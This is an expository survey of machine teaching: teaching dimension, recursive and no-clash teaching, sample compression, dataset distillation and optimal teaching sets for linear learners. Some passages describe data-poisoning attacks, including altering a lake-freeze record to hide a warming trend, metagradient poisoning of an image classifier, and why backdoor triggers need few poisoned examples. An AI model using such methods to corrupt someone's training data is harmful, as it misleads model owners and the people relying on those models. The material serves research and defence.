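# How little data it takes to instill a behavior: results from machine teaching, coresets and dataset distillation

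## Choosing training data for a learner you know

A machine-learning system gets much of its behavior from its training examples. Developers usually gather as many examples as they can, train on them, and then see how the system behaves. In machine teaching, somebody already knows what the trained system should do and searches for the smallest set of examples that will make it do that. Two neighboring fields, coreset selection and dataset distillation, try to shrink a large training set that already works. Security researchers who study data poisoning want to know how few bad examples an attacker has to slip into somebody else's data. These fields all study how little data it takes to produce a given behavior, but they count different things, so a reader familiar with one can badly misinterpret a number from another.

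### The learner as a map

A learner is a procedure $A$ that takes a training set $D$ and returns a model $A(D)$. The procedure includes everything about training that stays fixed: the architecture, the loss function, the starting weights and the number of passes over the data.

Ordinary machine learning uses this map to get a model from data. A teacher, meaning whoever chooses the examples, starts with a target model $\theta^*$ and looks for a dataset $D$ such that $A(D) = \theta^*$. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) calls this the inverse problem to machine learning. Often many datasets produce the target model. Any of them is a teaching set, and the teacher usually wants the smallest.

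Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, compare machine teaching to sending a coded message. The target is the message, the dataset is the code word, and the learner is a decoder that the sender cannot change. They also explain that a teacher who already has the target may still need to teach it, because there is often no other way to deliver it. A geologist cannot copy her rock categories into a student's head, so she chooses rocks to show the student. An attacker who wants a spam filter to pass certain messages may have no access to the filter's code, but can send it emails to learn from.

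### One cutoff, three ways to find it

The standard illustration is a very simple learning problem in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. Numbers below a hidden cutoff, say 0.3, are labeled negative, and the rest are labeled positive. The learner returns some cutoff that fits every example it has received. How many examples does it need to get within 0.001 of the true cutoff?

If $n$ examples are drawn at random, they lie about $1/n$ apart. The learner can narrow the cutoff only to the gap between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one, so its error is also about $1/n$. Reaching an error of 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 examples.

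An active learner picks its own inputs and requests their labels. It queries 0.5, gets "positive", and discards the upper half of the interval. It then queries 0.25, gets "negative", and discards everything below 0.25. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so after ten queries it is 1/1,024 wide.

A teacher who knows the cutoff is 0.3 can give 0.2995 as a negative example and 0.3005 as a positive one. Any cutoff that fits both examples is within 0.0005 of the true one. Two examples are enough for any level of precision, because the teacher can always move them closer together.

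| Who picks the examples | Examples for error $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ = 0.001 | $\epsilon$ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random draws) | about $1/\epsilon$ | about 1,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| The learner, by queries | about $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ | about 10 | about 20 |
| A teacher who knows the cutoff | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The teacher needs fewer examples because the teacher already knows where the cutoff is. The thousand random examples and the ten queries are used to find the cutoff, while the two taught examples only communicate it. The count of two therefore leaves out the work of finding the cutoff in the first place. It also leaves out how precisely the teacher has to specify each example. Writing 0.2995 takes four decimal places, and a smaller error takes more.

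*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) adds the rule that the teacher may communicate only through examples, which the learner must treat as ordinary data. If the learner instead expected a teacher, one example could be enough, because the learner could read the example's position as the cutoff. Theorists call a prior arrangement like this between teacher and learner collusion.

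The VC dimension is the usual measure of how many random examples a learner needs. It is the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Cutoffs have VC dimension 1, because a cutoff can give a single point either label but cannot make the smaller of two points positive and the larger one negative. Flat boundaries in $d$-dimensional space have VC dimension $d+1$, so a learner that relies on random data needs more of it as $d$ grows, but a teacher may not need more examples. A hard-margin support vector machine places its boundary as far as it can from both classes, and Zhu and colleagues show that two points, mirror images across the target boundary, teach it that boundary in any number of dimensions. The size of the smallest teaching set is called the teaching dimension, which is 2 in this case.

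### Knowing the learner

The pair of examples around 0.3 works on every learner that fits its data. Most teaching sets work on fewer learners, because most learners favor some models before they see any new data. A teacher has to account for this preference, called the learner's prior, whether it helps or hinders the teaching.

Zhu gives an example with a three-sided die whose faces have true probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The learner updates by Bayes' rule from a prior that leans the wrong way, roughly as if it had already seen six ones, three twos and one three. The best ten rolls to show it are no ones, two twos and eight threes, which overrepresent threes to offset the prior. Zhu's score adds the learner's remaining doubt to a penalty for the examples, so lower is better. This set scores 2.65, while ten rolls in the true proportions (1, 3 and 6) score 4.51. When Zhu removed the penalty,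 the optimizer kept adding rolls until it hit its computing limit at 3,215. The best number of rolls for the same learner and target can therefore be ten or thousands, depending on the penalty.

Language models have an enormous prior because developers first pretrain them, which means training them to predict text from a very large collection. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller dataset. In fine-tuning, the pretrained model is part of $A$, so the new examples only have to teach the difference between its current behavior and the target. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, to prefer something such as cats. The researchers trained it for three passes over 400 question-and-answer pairs, such as "What is your favorite animal?" and "Cats". The model could already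 write English and answer questions about animals, so the pairs only had to shift one preference. Fewer than 400 pairs might also have worked, since the researchers needed the model only as a tool for another experiment and weren't looking for the minimum.

Zhu's framework assumes that the teacher can predict what the learner will do with any dataset, which he concedes is a strong assumption. Nobody can invert a large neural network's training by hand, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) found a partial substitute in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. They describe the training setup by a list of numbers $z$, such as a weight on each training example, and score the trained model $A(z)$ with a function $\phi$. The gradient of $f(z) = \phi(A(z))$, called the "metagradient", gives the direction in which to change $z$ to raise or lower the score. Computing it the obvious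 way requires storing every intermediate state of training. Their algorithm stores a few and reruns short stretches of training to recover the others, which makes exact metagradients possible for models with billions of parameters.

Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients both to pick better training data and to poison an image classifier, reducing its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 benchmark from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had only reduced it to 91%. Standard training routines often produced infinite or useless metagradients, so the researchers redesigned the routines to behave more smoothly, which someone who only supplies data cannot do. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) extends the method to bigger models and mixed datasets by learning a rule that weights each example based on its features, so data collected later needs no new optimization.

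A learner may also respond differently each time. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) tested GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on five candidate concepts: multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17. The teacher showed the model one number divisible by exactly one of the five, so every such number was logically a complete teaching set of size one. In practice, some numbers worked nearly always and others nearly never. The model named the wrong concept less than 10% of the time for numbers on which it made few mistakes in separate divisibility checks. A teacher who ignored those mistakes could choose numbers with error rates above 50%, and in some cases 100%. The prompt asked outright which of the five divides the number, so the task was closer to arithmetic than to learning, but it shows that teaching sets of the same size can differ greatly in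 effect.

### Three different minimums

"How few examples does it take?" can be a question about the smallest complete training set, as it is for the cutoff and the die. The learner receives only the teacher's examples, which have to overcome only the learner's prior. Fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset also fits here if the pretrained model counts as the starting point.

It can also mean the smallest stand-in for a training set that already exists. Mittal, Mehra and Kimball (2026), in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification*, define the two main versions side by side. In both, the goal is a small set $S$ of fixed size that minimizes

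$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(f_D)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_S)]\,\right|,$$

the gap in average loss on fresh inputs between a model trained on the full data $D$ and a model trained on $S$. If $S$ has to consist of real examples from $D$, it is a coreset. If the researcher may synthesize the examples, it is a distilled dataset, often with only 10 or 50 images per class. Distillers frequently add soft labels: where an ordinary label names one correct class, a soft label gives a probability for every class, which another model supplies. Each of these examples therefore holds more information than an ordinary one. And every method Mittal and colleagues list needs the full dataset to begin with. What it saves is later training time and storage, not the work of collecting data.

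The remaining meaning of "how little data" is the smallest addition to a large set that somebody else controls. In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) let an attacker add or change at most $B$ items in the victim's original data. The victim then trains on the result without noticing the changes. The added or changed items are poisoned examples, and the smallest number that achieves the attacker's aim is the attack budget. Mathematically, the attacker is a teacher who controls only part of the training data.

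The cutoff example shows how many more examples an attacker needs when the training set also contains clean data. Suppose the victim has 1,000 random examples with the true cutoff at 0.3, and its learner picks whichever cutoff misclassifies the fewest examples. About 200 of the clean examples lie between 0.3 and 0.5, all of them positive. To move the cutoff to 0.5, an attacker must add somewhat more than 200 examples just below 0.5, falsely labeled negative. A teacher who controlled the whole training set could teach the same learner the same cutoff with two examples.

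That arithmetic assumes that the clean data contradict the attacker's examples. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition, called the trigger, such as an odd phrase in a prompt. Clean data seldom contain the trigger, so few clean examples counteract the backdoor, and the attacker should need far less than a majority of the data.

### When the target is a behavior

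So far the target has mostly been one particular model. But people who train or attack AI systems will usually accept any model that behaves the way they want. Zhu and colleagues express this with a condition $\Psi$ that is true or false of a model, such as "assigns this particular email to the inbox". The target is then the set of all models for which $\Psi$ is true.

A larger target never makes teaching harder. Any dataset that produces a specific model with the behavior also produces the behavior, so teaching the behavior never takes more examples than teaching that model. For example, no finite set of examples forces every data-fitting learner to choose a cutoff of exactly 0.3, because there is always a gap between 0.3 and the nearest example below it. Two examples can get the cutoff within any chosen error. But if the teacher only wants the learner to label 0.7 positive, the single example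 0.7, marked positive, is enough.

The same idea helps with learners that infer a demonstrator's reward function from demonstrations. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines the problem as finding the fewest demonstrations that lead the learner to a reward function whose best policy performs about as well as the demonstrator's. The learner doesn't have to recover the demonstrator's exact reward function.

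Mei and Zhu work out an attack with a behavior target on real data, the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000 (101 data points). Ordinary linear regression gives a slope of about −0.1 days per year, a warming trend. The attacker wants to hide the trend, and any slope that isn't negative will do. The best attack changes a single year if the attacker minimizes the total number of days altered, and spreads over the record if the attacker minimizes the sum of squared changes. By their formulas, the one-year attack has to shift the count at one end of the record by about 170 days, while the spread-out attack changes every year except the middle one, but none by more than about 5 days. The one-year attack changes a hundredth as many examples, but a person checking the data would catch it.

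Behavior targets are even harder to reach when the teacher also wants to limit side effects. Mei and Zhu's attacker wants the poisoned model to stay close to the original apart from the planned change, because operators would soon replace a spam filter that suddenly let all spam through. Each added requirement removes models from the target set and can raise the number of examples needed.

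## Teaching dimension: the fewest examples that single out a target

How many examples a teacher needs depends on what else the learner might return. Learning theorists usually study this with classifiers that label each input positive or negative. They call each classifier a concept, and the set the learner might return a concept class. The teacher and the learner both know the class, but only the teacher knows the target. Each example is an input paired with the target's label for it.

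### Ruling out every alternative

The most cautious learner keeps every concept that fits the examples and settles on one only when no other is left. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, defined the teaching dimension for this learner, and Shinohara and Miyano arrived at the same idea independently in 1991. A set of inputs $Y$, shown with their labels, is a teaching set for a concept $c$ if every other concept in the class $\mathcal{C}$ labels at least one input in $Y$ differently. The teaching dimension of the class is the number of examples that its hardest concept needs:

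$$\mathrm{TD}(\mathcal{C}) = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\ \min\{|Y| : Y \text{ is a teaching set for } c\}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 1,001 concepts. Each of 1,000 "singletons" labels one input positive and the rest negative, and the "empty concept" labels everything negative. A singleton can be taught with one example, its positive input. The empty concept takes all 1,000 examples, because if the teacher leaves out any input, the singleton for that input still fits. With $t$ inputs, the empty concept takes $t$ examples. For the same reason, confirming that a finished model has no exceptions among the 1,000 inputs would take 1,000 checks. Yet the VC dimension is only 1, since no concept labels two inputs positive.

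The gap can even be infinite. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (Moran, Shpilka and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of cutoffs on the rational numbers. Cutoffs also have VC dimension 1, but no finite set of examples singles one out exactly, as the previous section explained.

The teaching dimension can also be much smaller than the VC dimension. For instance, a class can have 1,024 concepts that together label 10 inputs in every possible way, with an extra input for each concept, its "tag", that only that concept labels positive. The VC dimension is 10, because the class labels the original 10 inputs in every way and would need 2,048 concepts to do the same for 11 inputs. But a teacher can teach any of these concepts with one example, its tag.

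Neither the teaching dimension nor the VC dimension bounds the other. Simon and Telle (2026), in *Matching-based Parameters in Machine Teaching*, describe a general reason. Adding inputs to a class without adding concepts can never lower the VC dimension, because any set of inputs that the class could label in every possible way is still there. For most measures of teaching, adding inputs can never raise the number of examples needed, because the teacher has more examples to choose from.

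### Learners that expect a teacher

Suppose the teacher in the singleton class shows one negative example. The cautious learner crosses off one singleton and still has 1,000 concepts left. A learner that takes the teacher's competence into account can return the empty concept after this one example, because a competent teacher would have shown the positive input if the target were a singleton.

Recursive teaching turns this into a general procedure. It removes the concepts with the smallest teaching sets from the class, then repeats with what remains. Each teaching set only has to distinguish its concept from the others still in the class. Chen, Cheng and Tang, in *On the Recursive Teaching Dimension of VC Classes*, define the recursive teaching dimension as the smallest $t$ for which some ordering $c_1, c_2, \dots$ gives every $c_i$ a teaching set of at most $t$ examples within $\{c_i, c_{i+1},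 \dots\}$. In the singleton class, all 1,000 singletons are removed first, with one example each. The empty concept is then alone and needs no examples. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore 1, compared with a teaching dimension of 1,000. The teacher and the learner can each work out the order from the class itself, so they don't have to agree on it beforehand.

The order amounts to a preference, because when several concepts fit the examples, the learner returns the one that comes latest. In preference-based teaching, the learner starts with a ranking of the concepts and returns the highest-ranked one that fits. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2020) describes different models of teaching in terms of preferences so that they can be compared.

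Intervals of whole numbers between 1 and 100 show how a preference can reduce the number of examples needed. To teach the interval from 30 to 60 to a cautious learner, a teacher needs four examples, with 29 and 61 as negatives and 30 and 60 as positives. If the learner prefers the shortest interval that fits, the two positives are enough. This preference is a prior in the sense of the previous section, and here it halves the number of examples. A learner that prefers the longest interval would still need three, because the two negatives alone also fit the interval from 62 to 100, which is longer than the target.

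Recursion does not help with some classes, such as the 1,024 labelings of 10 inputs without the tags. For each input, every concept has a neighbor that differs from it only on that input, so every concept needs all 10 labels. There is no easier concept to remove first, so the recursive teaching dimension is also 10.

The recursive teaching dimension is at most $\log_2|\mathcal{C}|$, where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of concepts. Moran and colleagues credit this bound to a simple halving argument. The teacher picks any input on which the remaining concepts disagree and keeps the concepts that give it the rarer label, which are at most half of them. After at most $\log_2|\mathcal{C}|$ steps one concept is left, and the chosen inputs form its teaching set. The teacher then removes that concept and repeats the process on the rest.

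### Collusion and the no-clash count

If the learner may expect a teacher, the two could agree on a code. Simon and Telle describe the standard trick, which is to put the concepts and the inputs in order and use the $i$-th input to mean the $i$-th concept. More generally, a codebook assigns each concept its own small set of correctly labeled examples, and the learner looks up the set it receives. With 10 inputs there are 1,161 different sets of at most three labeled examples, enough to give each of the 1,024 labelings a different set that fits it. The codebook reduces the number of examples needed from 10 to 3, but it ignores how the concepts are related and works for any class with suitable numbers of concepts and inputs.

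*Teaching a Smarter Learner* (Goldman and Mathias, 1993) proposed a rule that most later models of teaching follow. If the learner returns the target after seeing its teaching set, it must still return the target when somebody adds more examples labeled correctly for that target. Codebooks usually break this rule. Suppose there are three inputs, and a codebook uses "the first input is negative" for the concept − − − and "the second input is negative" for the concept − − +. Both examples are true of both concepts, so a learner that receives them together would have to return both concepts. The one-example trick for cutoffs in the previous section, where the learner reads the example's position as the cutoff, fails in the same way because after a second example the learner can't tell which position to read.

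Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, showed how few examples a teacher can use under the Goldman-Mathias rule. Let $T(c)$ be the examples that the teacher uses for $c$. Two concepts clash if each fits the other's examples, and a learner can follow the rule exactly when no two concepts clash. If $c$ and $c'$ clash, both fit the combined set $T(c) \cup T(c')$, and the rule would force the learner to return both. If no two concepts clash, then for any set of examples at most one concept both fits the whole set and has its own teaching examples inside it, and the learner can return that one. The no-clash teaching dimension is the smallest possible size of the largest $T(c)$ when no two concepts clash, so it is the lowest count possible under the rule.

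It can be lower than the recursive count. Here is an assignment for the four labelings of two inputs, $a$ and $b$:

| Target ($a$, $b$) | Example shown | Other concept that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| − − | $a$ is negative | − + |
| − + | $b$ is positive | + + |
| + + | $a$ is positive | + − |
| + − | $b$ is negative | − − |

Each example leaves two candidates, but one example is always enough because no two concepts fit each other's examples. No ranking of the concepts could achieve this, because the learner would have to prefer − − to − +, − + to + +, + + to + −, and + − to − −, which is a cycle. The table works as a code, since the learner can infer the label of the other input from the teacher's choice of which input to show. The rule allows this because additional true labels never mislead the learner.

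The same table works on 10 inputs if the teacher splits them into five pairs and shows one example per pair. Five examples are then enough to teach any of the 1,024 labelings, and no assignment of teaching sets can guarantee fewer. If two labelings differ on only one input, at least one of their teaching sets must contain that input. There are 5,120 such pairs of labelings, so the 1,024 teaching sets must contain at least 5,120 examples in total, or at least five each on average.

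| Examples for the hardest concept | Singletons and empty concept, 1,000 inputs | All labelings of 10 inputs | All labelings of 10 inputs, with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious learner | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Recursive teaching | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| No-clash teaching | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Codebook | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| *VC dimension, for comparison* | *1* | *10* | *10* |

The targets and the available examples are the same all the way down each column. Only the learner's way of interpreting the examples changes.

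Restricting the teacher to positive examples can also increase the number needed. *The Computational Complexity of Positive Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (2025) gives the example of points arranged in a ring, where each concept consists of all points within some distance of a center. Two examples per concept are enough for no-clash teaching when negative examples are allowed, but no fixed number of positive examples is enough for rings of every size.

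### Teaching compared with learning from random data

The cautious learner does badly on the singleton class, and recursive teaching fixes that case. This raises the question of whether recursive teaching makes every finite class that is easy to learn from random examples easy to teach. It does for classes of VC dimension 1, whose recursive teaching dimension is also 1. Chen and colleagues review the proof, which is due to Kuhlmann.

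Choose an input $i$ and a label for it so that as few concepts as possible, but at least one, give $i$ that label. Suppose two concepts do. They must differ on some other input $j$. Since the VC dimension is 1, the class can't label $i$ and $j$ in all four ways, so the concepts with the opposite label on $i$ must all agree on $j$. The other label on $j$ then occurs only among the concepts with the chosen label on $i$, and not in all of them. Fewer concepts share it than share the chosen label, which contradicts our choice. So only one concept has the chosen label on $i$, and a single example teaches it. Removing a concept never raises the VC dimension, so the same argument applies to the remaining concepts.

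The recursive teaching dimension can exceed the VC dimension even when the VC dimension is only 2. Warmuth's class is an example. It has ten concepts on five inputs arranged in a circle. Five of the concepts label two neighboring inputs positive, and the other five label two neighbors and the input opposite them positive. Any choice of two inputs and their labels fits two or three of the ten concepts, so no concept has a teaching set of size 2, and the recursive teaching dimension is 3.

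Chen and colleagues looked for larger gaps by writing the requirements as a logical formula and using software to search for a solution. They found a class of 100 concepts on 12 inputs with VC dimension 3 and recursive teaching dimension 5. Combining $k$ independent copies gives VC dimension $3k$ and recursive teaching dimension $5k$, so classes with a ratio of 5/3 exist for arbitrarily large VC dimension.

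They also proved the first upper bound that depends only on the VC dimension $d$, $2^{d+1}(d-2) + d + 4$. A year later, *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reduced the growth from exponential to quadratic, with a bound of about $39.4d^2 - 3.6d$. The older bound is still lower up to $d = 7$. For $d = 2$ it gives 6, while the worst known class needs 3 examples. For $d = 30$, the older bound is about 60 billion and the quadratic one about 35,000, while the worst known class needs 50.

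Simon and Zilles asked in 2015 whether some constant times $d$ is always enough. Nobody has answered this yet. Simon and Telle listed it as a big open problem in May 2026, when the quadratic bound was still the best known. A November 2026 paper on sample compression, discussed below, cites the same bound.

The stronger conjecture for no-clash teaching is that $d$ examples are always enough, with no constant factor. The quadratic bound applies here too, since the no-clash count never exceeds the recursive one. Warmuth's class fits the conjecture. For a concept with two positives, the teacher shows both. For a concept with three, the teacher shows the isolated positive and the positive two places clockwise from it. No two of the ten concepts clash with these examples, so two examples are enough.

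*The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026) claims to prove the conjecture for all finite classes, but the proof depends on a false lemma. Its procedure finds sets of $d$ labeled examples that fit exactly one concept, assigns each set to its concept, removes those concepts and repeats. This works in four rounds on the paper's own example, a class of ten concepts on four inputs. The lemma is that at least one such set exists in every round, and Warmuth's class is a counterexample. There $d$ is 2 and every pair of labeled examples fits at least two concepts, so the procedure can't start. If the lemma were true, the procedure would also show that the *recursive* teaching dimension never exceeds $d$, which Warmuth's class had already disproved. The conjecture may still be true, but this argument doesn't prove it.

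In October 2026, Khazaliya and Kuske still described the question as open in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*. They proved the conjectured inequality for one family, in which the inputs are the points of a network that can be drawn without any lines crossing, and each concept consists of one point and its direct neighbors. They showed that two examples per concept are always enough for this family, improving on the best earlier bound of five.

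One kind of teaching does stay within the VC dimension, but it replaces the Goldman-Mathias rule with other conditions. Simon and Telle describe it as a series of rounds, starting with every concept's complete list of labels. Each round cuts every list to a part of itself that isn't contained in any other concept's list from the previous round. In the singleton class, the first round can cut each singleton's list to its one positive example, but the empty concept has to keep all 1,000 negatives, because any 999 of them also appear on some singleton's full list. The singletons' lists then contain no negatives, so in the second round the empty concept needs only one. With the best choices along the way, the number of examples left at the end never exceeds the VC dimension or the recursive teaching dimension. One of the conditions this method satisfies is that no concept's final list contains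 another's.

### Sample compression

In a related problem, the teacher must choose a few examples from a given labeled sample so that a fixed procedure can recover all of the sample's labels from them. For intervals, as Moran and colleagues point out, the leftmost and rightmost positive examples are enough, however large the sample is. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced these sample compression schemes in 1986 and showed that a class with a small scheme is learnable from random examples. They asked whether, conversely, every class of VC dimension $d$ has a scheme whose size depends only on $d$.

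Compression is harder than teaching in that the compressor can keep only examples from the sample, while a teacher can use any input, but easier in that the compressor and the procedure that recovers the labels can use any code fixed beforehand, along with a few extra bits. Applying a compression scheme to a concept's complete list of labels amounts to teaching with a codebook. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that no-clash teaching can match the efficiency of sample compression if any collusion-free model can.

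For a decade, the best general scheme had a size exponential in $d$. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) proved that $O(d^2 \log^2 d)$ examples and $O(d \log^2 d)$ extra bits are always enough. An AI system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the result autonomously.

Their scheme uses most of its examples without their labels. The two sides first agree on a fixed order for all the concepts. The compressor then picks $O(d^2 \log^2 d)$ inputs from the sample. Concepts that give all these inputs the same labels form a group, and the earliest concept in each group joins a pool. A class of VC dimension $d$ can label $k$ inputs in at most $(k+1)^d$ ways, which limits the size of the pool. Another $O(d \log d)$ examples, with their labels, determine the weight of each concept in the pool, and a weighted vote recovers every label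 in the sample. The hard part of the proof is showing that a small set of inputs always produces a good enough pool, even though the order of the concepts is arbitrary rather than tailored to the class, as it is in recursive teaching.

The vote may produce a classifier that isn't in the class. Chernikov (2026), in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*, showed that a scheme can always return a member of the class, but with a size again exponential in $d$. Some classes need at least $d$ examples. Chernikov notes that even after the result of Cai and colleagues, it remains open whether a constant times $d$ is always enough.

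### Finding the smallest set

If the class is short enough to list, a teacher can easily check a teaching set for the cautious learner by comparing the target's labels on it with those of every other concept. Finding the smallest teaching set is much harder. Each input eliminates the concepts that disagree with the target on it, and the teacher wants the fewest inputs that together eliminate every concept but the target. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A teacher who can accept a larger set can repeatedly choose the input that eliminates the most remaining concepts. The resulting set is at most about $\ln|\mathcal{C}|$ times the minimum size, or about seven times for 1,024 concepts.

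The obvious way to compute the recursive teaching dimension is to try every small set of inputs in every round. Since the dimension is at most $\log_2|\mathcal{C}|$, this takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps for a class whose full table has size $n$, or about $10^{30}$ steps at $n = 1{,}000$. *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (2023) shows that no method can do fundamentally better if the exponential time hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is a widely used assumption that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve.

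In the networks that Khazaliya and Kuske studied, two examples per concept are always enough for no-clash teaching, but deciding whether one is enough is NP-complete.

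## Teaching learners that optimize, and why examples are not bits

Most modern learners search for the parameters with the lowest loss, a score of how badly a model fits its data. They return a single model rather than keeping a list of the concepts that still fit, so the classical count does not apply to them. As the first section showed, two examples can teach a support vector machine an exact boundary, but no finite set can teach one to the cautious learner. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, extended the teaching dimension to learners that optimize.

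### Training inside a search for data

Zhu and colleagues write teaching as one optimization problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{D}\ R(\hat w) + \mu\, C(D) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat w = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(x,y,w) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training. The learner looks for parameters $w$ that fit the examples, with a regularizer of strength $\lambda$ that penalizes large parameters. In the outer problem, the teacher picks the dataset $D$. $R$ measures how far the trained model is from the target, $C$ is a penalty on the dataset, and $\mu$ is the weight of that penalty.

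A teacher can also minimize the cost for an acceptable error, or minimize the error within a fixed budget. When the inner problem is the cautious learner and the error must be zero, the minimum number of examples is the teaching dimension from the previous section. Dataset distillation and data poisoning usually fix the budget.

The nested problem is hard because the teacher has to train a model to evaluate each dataset. For simple learners, algebra can replace the training. The gradient of the training objective is zero at its minimum, so the teacher can solve directly for data that make the gradient zero at the target.

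### One example for any number of parameters

Ridge regression predicts a number, the inner product $x \cdot w$ of an input and the parameters. With a single example, it minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x \cdot w - y)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The gradient is $(x \cdot w - y)\,x + \lambda w$. Setting it to zero at a nonzero target $w^*$ gives

$$(y - x \cdot w^*)\,x = \lambda w^* ,$$

so the input has to lie along the same line as the target. Let $x = a w^*$ for any nonzero number $a$. Then $x \cdot w^* = a\lVert w^*\rVert^2$, and solving for the label gives

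$$y = a\lVert w^*\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{a} .$$

The objective is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, so the learner returns exactly $w^*$.

For $w^* = (3, 4)$, $\lambda = 1$ and $a = 1$, the example is $x = (3, 4)$ with label $y = 26$. The target predicts 25 for this input, 1 below the label, so the first part of the gradient is $-1 \times (3, 4)$. The regularizer adds $1 \times (3, 4)$, and the two cancel. The label has to be higher than the target's prediction because the regularizer shrinks the parameters. With a label of 25, the learner would return about (2.88, 3.85).

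The same method works for a million parameters. Without the regularizer, the teacher would need as many examples as there are parameters, since each example gives the learner only one equation. The regularizer removes any component of $w$ that does not affect the fit to the data, so after one example the learner can return only a multiple of the input. The teacher therefore chooses an input that points in the target's direction and a label that sets its length.

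### Why classifiers can need more

In ridge regression, the teacher can give a single example as much influence as necessary by changing its label. In classification, labels are only +1 or −1, and the loss limits how much influence each example can have.

A support vector machine (SVM) uses the loss $\max(0,\ 1 - y\,x \cdot w)$, so an example no longer affects training once $y\,x \cdot w$ exceeds 1. At the target $w^*$, the regularizer's pull $\lambda w^*$ has to equal the combined pull of the examples, each of which contributes at most $y\,x$. Taking the inner product of both sides with $w^*$ shows that the examples' contributions must add up to $\lambda \lVert w^*\rVert^2$, and each example can contribute at most 1. The teacher therefore needs at least $\lambda\lVert w^*\rVert^2$ examples, rounded up, and Liu and Zhu show that this many are enough. Logistic regression takes more examples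 because each contributes at most about 0.2785 to the same total.

| Learner | Examples for exact parameters | With $w^* = (3,4)$, $\lambda = 1$ | Examples for the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 1 | does not apply |
| SVM | $\lceil \lambda\lVert w^*\rVert^2 \rceil$ | 25 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | $\lceil \lambda\lVert w^*\rVert^2 / 0.2785 \rceil$ | 90 | 1 |

These counts are for models without an offset, a constant that lets the boundary miss the origin. With an offset, ridge regression needs two examples for any target that depends on the input, and teaching a decision boundary also takes two. Teaching exact parameters takes $2\lceil \lambda\lVert w^*\rVert^2/2 \rceil$ examples for the SVM and $2\lceil \lambda\lVert w^*\rVert^2/0.557 \rceil$ for logistic regression. Both counts are at most one above the true minimum.

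Teaching the boundary takes fewer examples than teaching exact parameters because many parameter vectors produce the same boundary. The vectors (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) classify every input identically, but an SVM can be taught the second with only one example because its length is 1. As with the behavior targets in the first section, teaching is easier when more models are acceptable.

Liu and Zhu describe the regularizer as a prior. It favors $w = 0$, so teaching that target requires no data. For any other target, the number of examples needed to teach an SVM is proportional to the prior's strength $\lambda$ and to the target's squared distance from zero.

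### Counting bits

The single example in the ridge result is as large as the model it teaches, so it doesn't compress the model. For a model with a million parameters, the input has a million coordinates. At 16 bits each, they take up 2 megabytes, the same as the parameters. In the SVM case, by contrast, the 25 examples that teach (3, 4) can all be copies of one positive example, (0.12, 0.16), so together they hold little more information than that example and the number 25.

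A counting argument gives a minimum in bits. A learner that always returns the same model from the same data needs a different dataset for each target. If there are $M$ possible targets, the teacher must choose among at least $M$ datasets, and a choice among $M$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 M$ bits. The 1,024 labelings of ten inputs from the previous section therefore need 10 bits, however few examples the teacher uses:

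| How the teacher teaches one of 1,024 labelings | Examples | What the teacher chooses | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious learner | 10 | the label of each input | 10 |
| No-clash teaching | 5 | for each pair of inputs, which one to show and its label | 10 |
| Codebook | at most 3 | one of 1,024 agreed sets | 10 |
| Tags | 1 | one of 1,024 tags | 10 |

The methods that use fewer examples pack more information into the choice of each one. Capping the number of examples therefore only weakly limits what a dataset can teach if each example can be long and freely chosen.

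### A prior that favors the target

The minimum of 10 bits assumes that every target is equally likely. If the teacher and the learner share a prior that assigns probability $p$ to the target, an efficient code needs only about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. For example, a target with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits.

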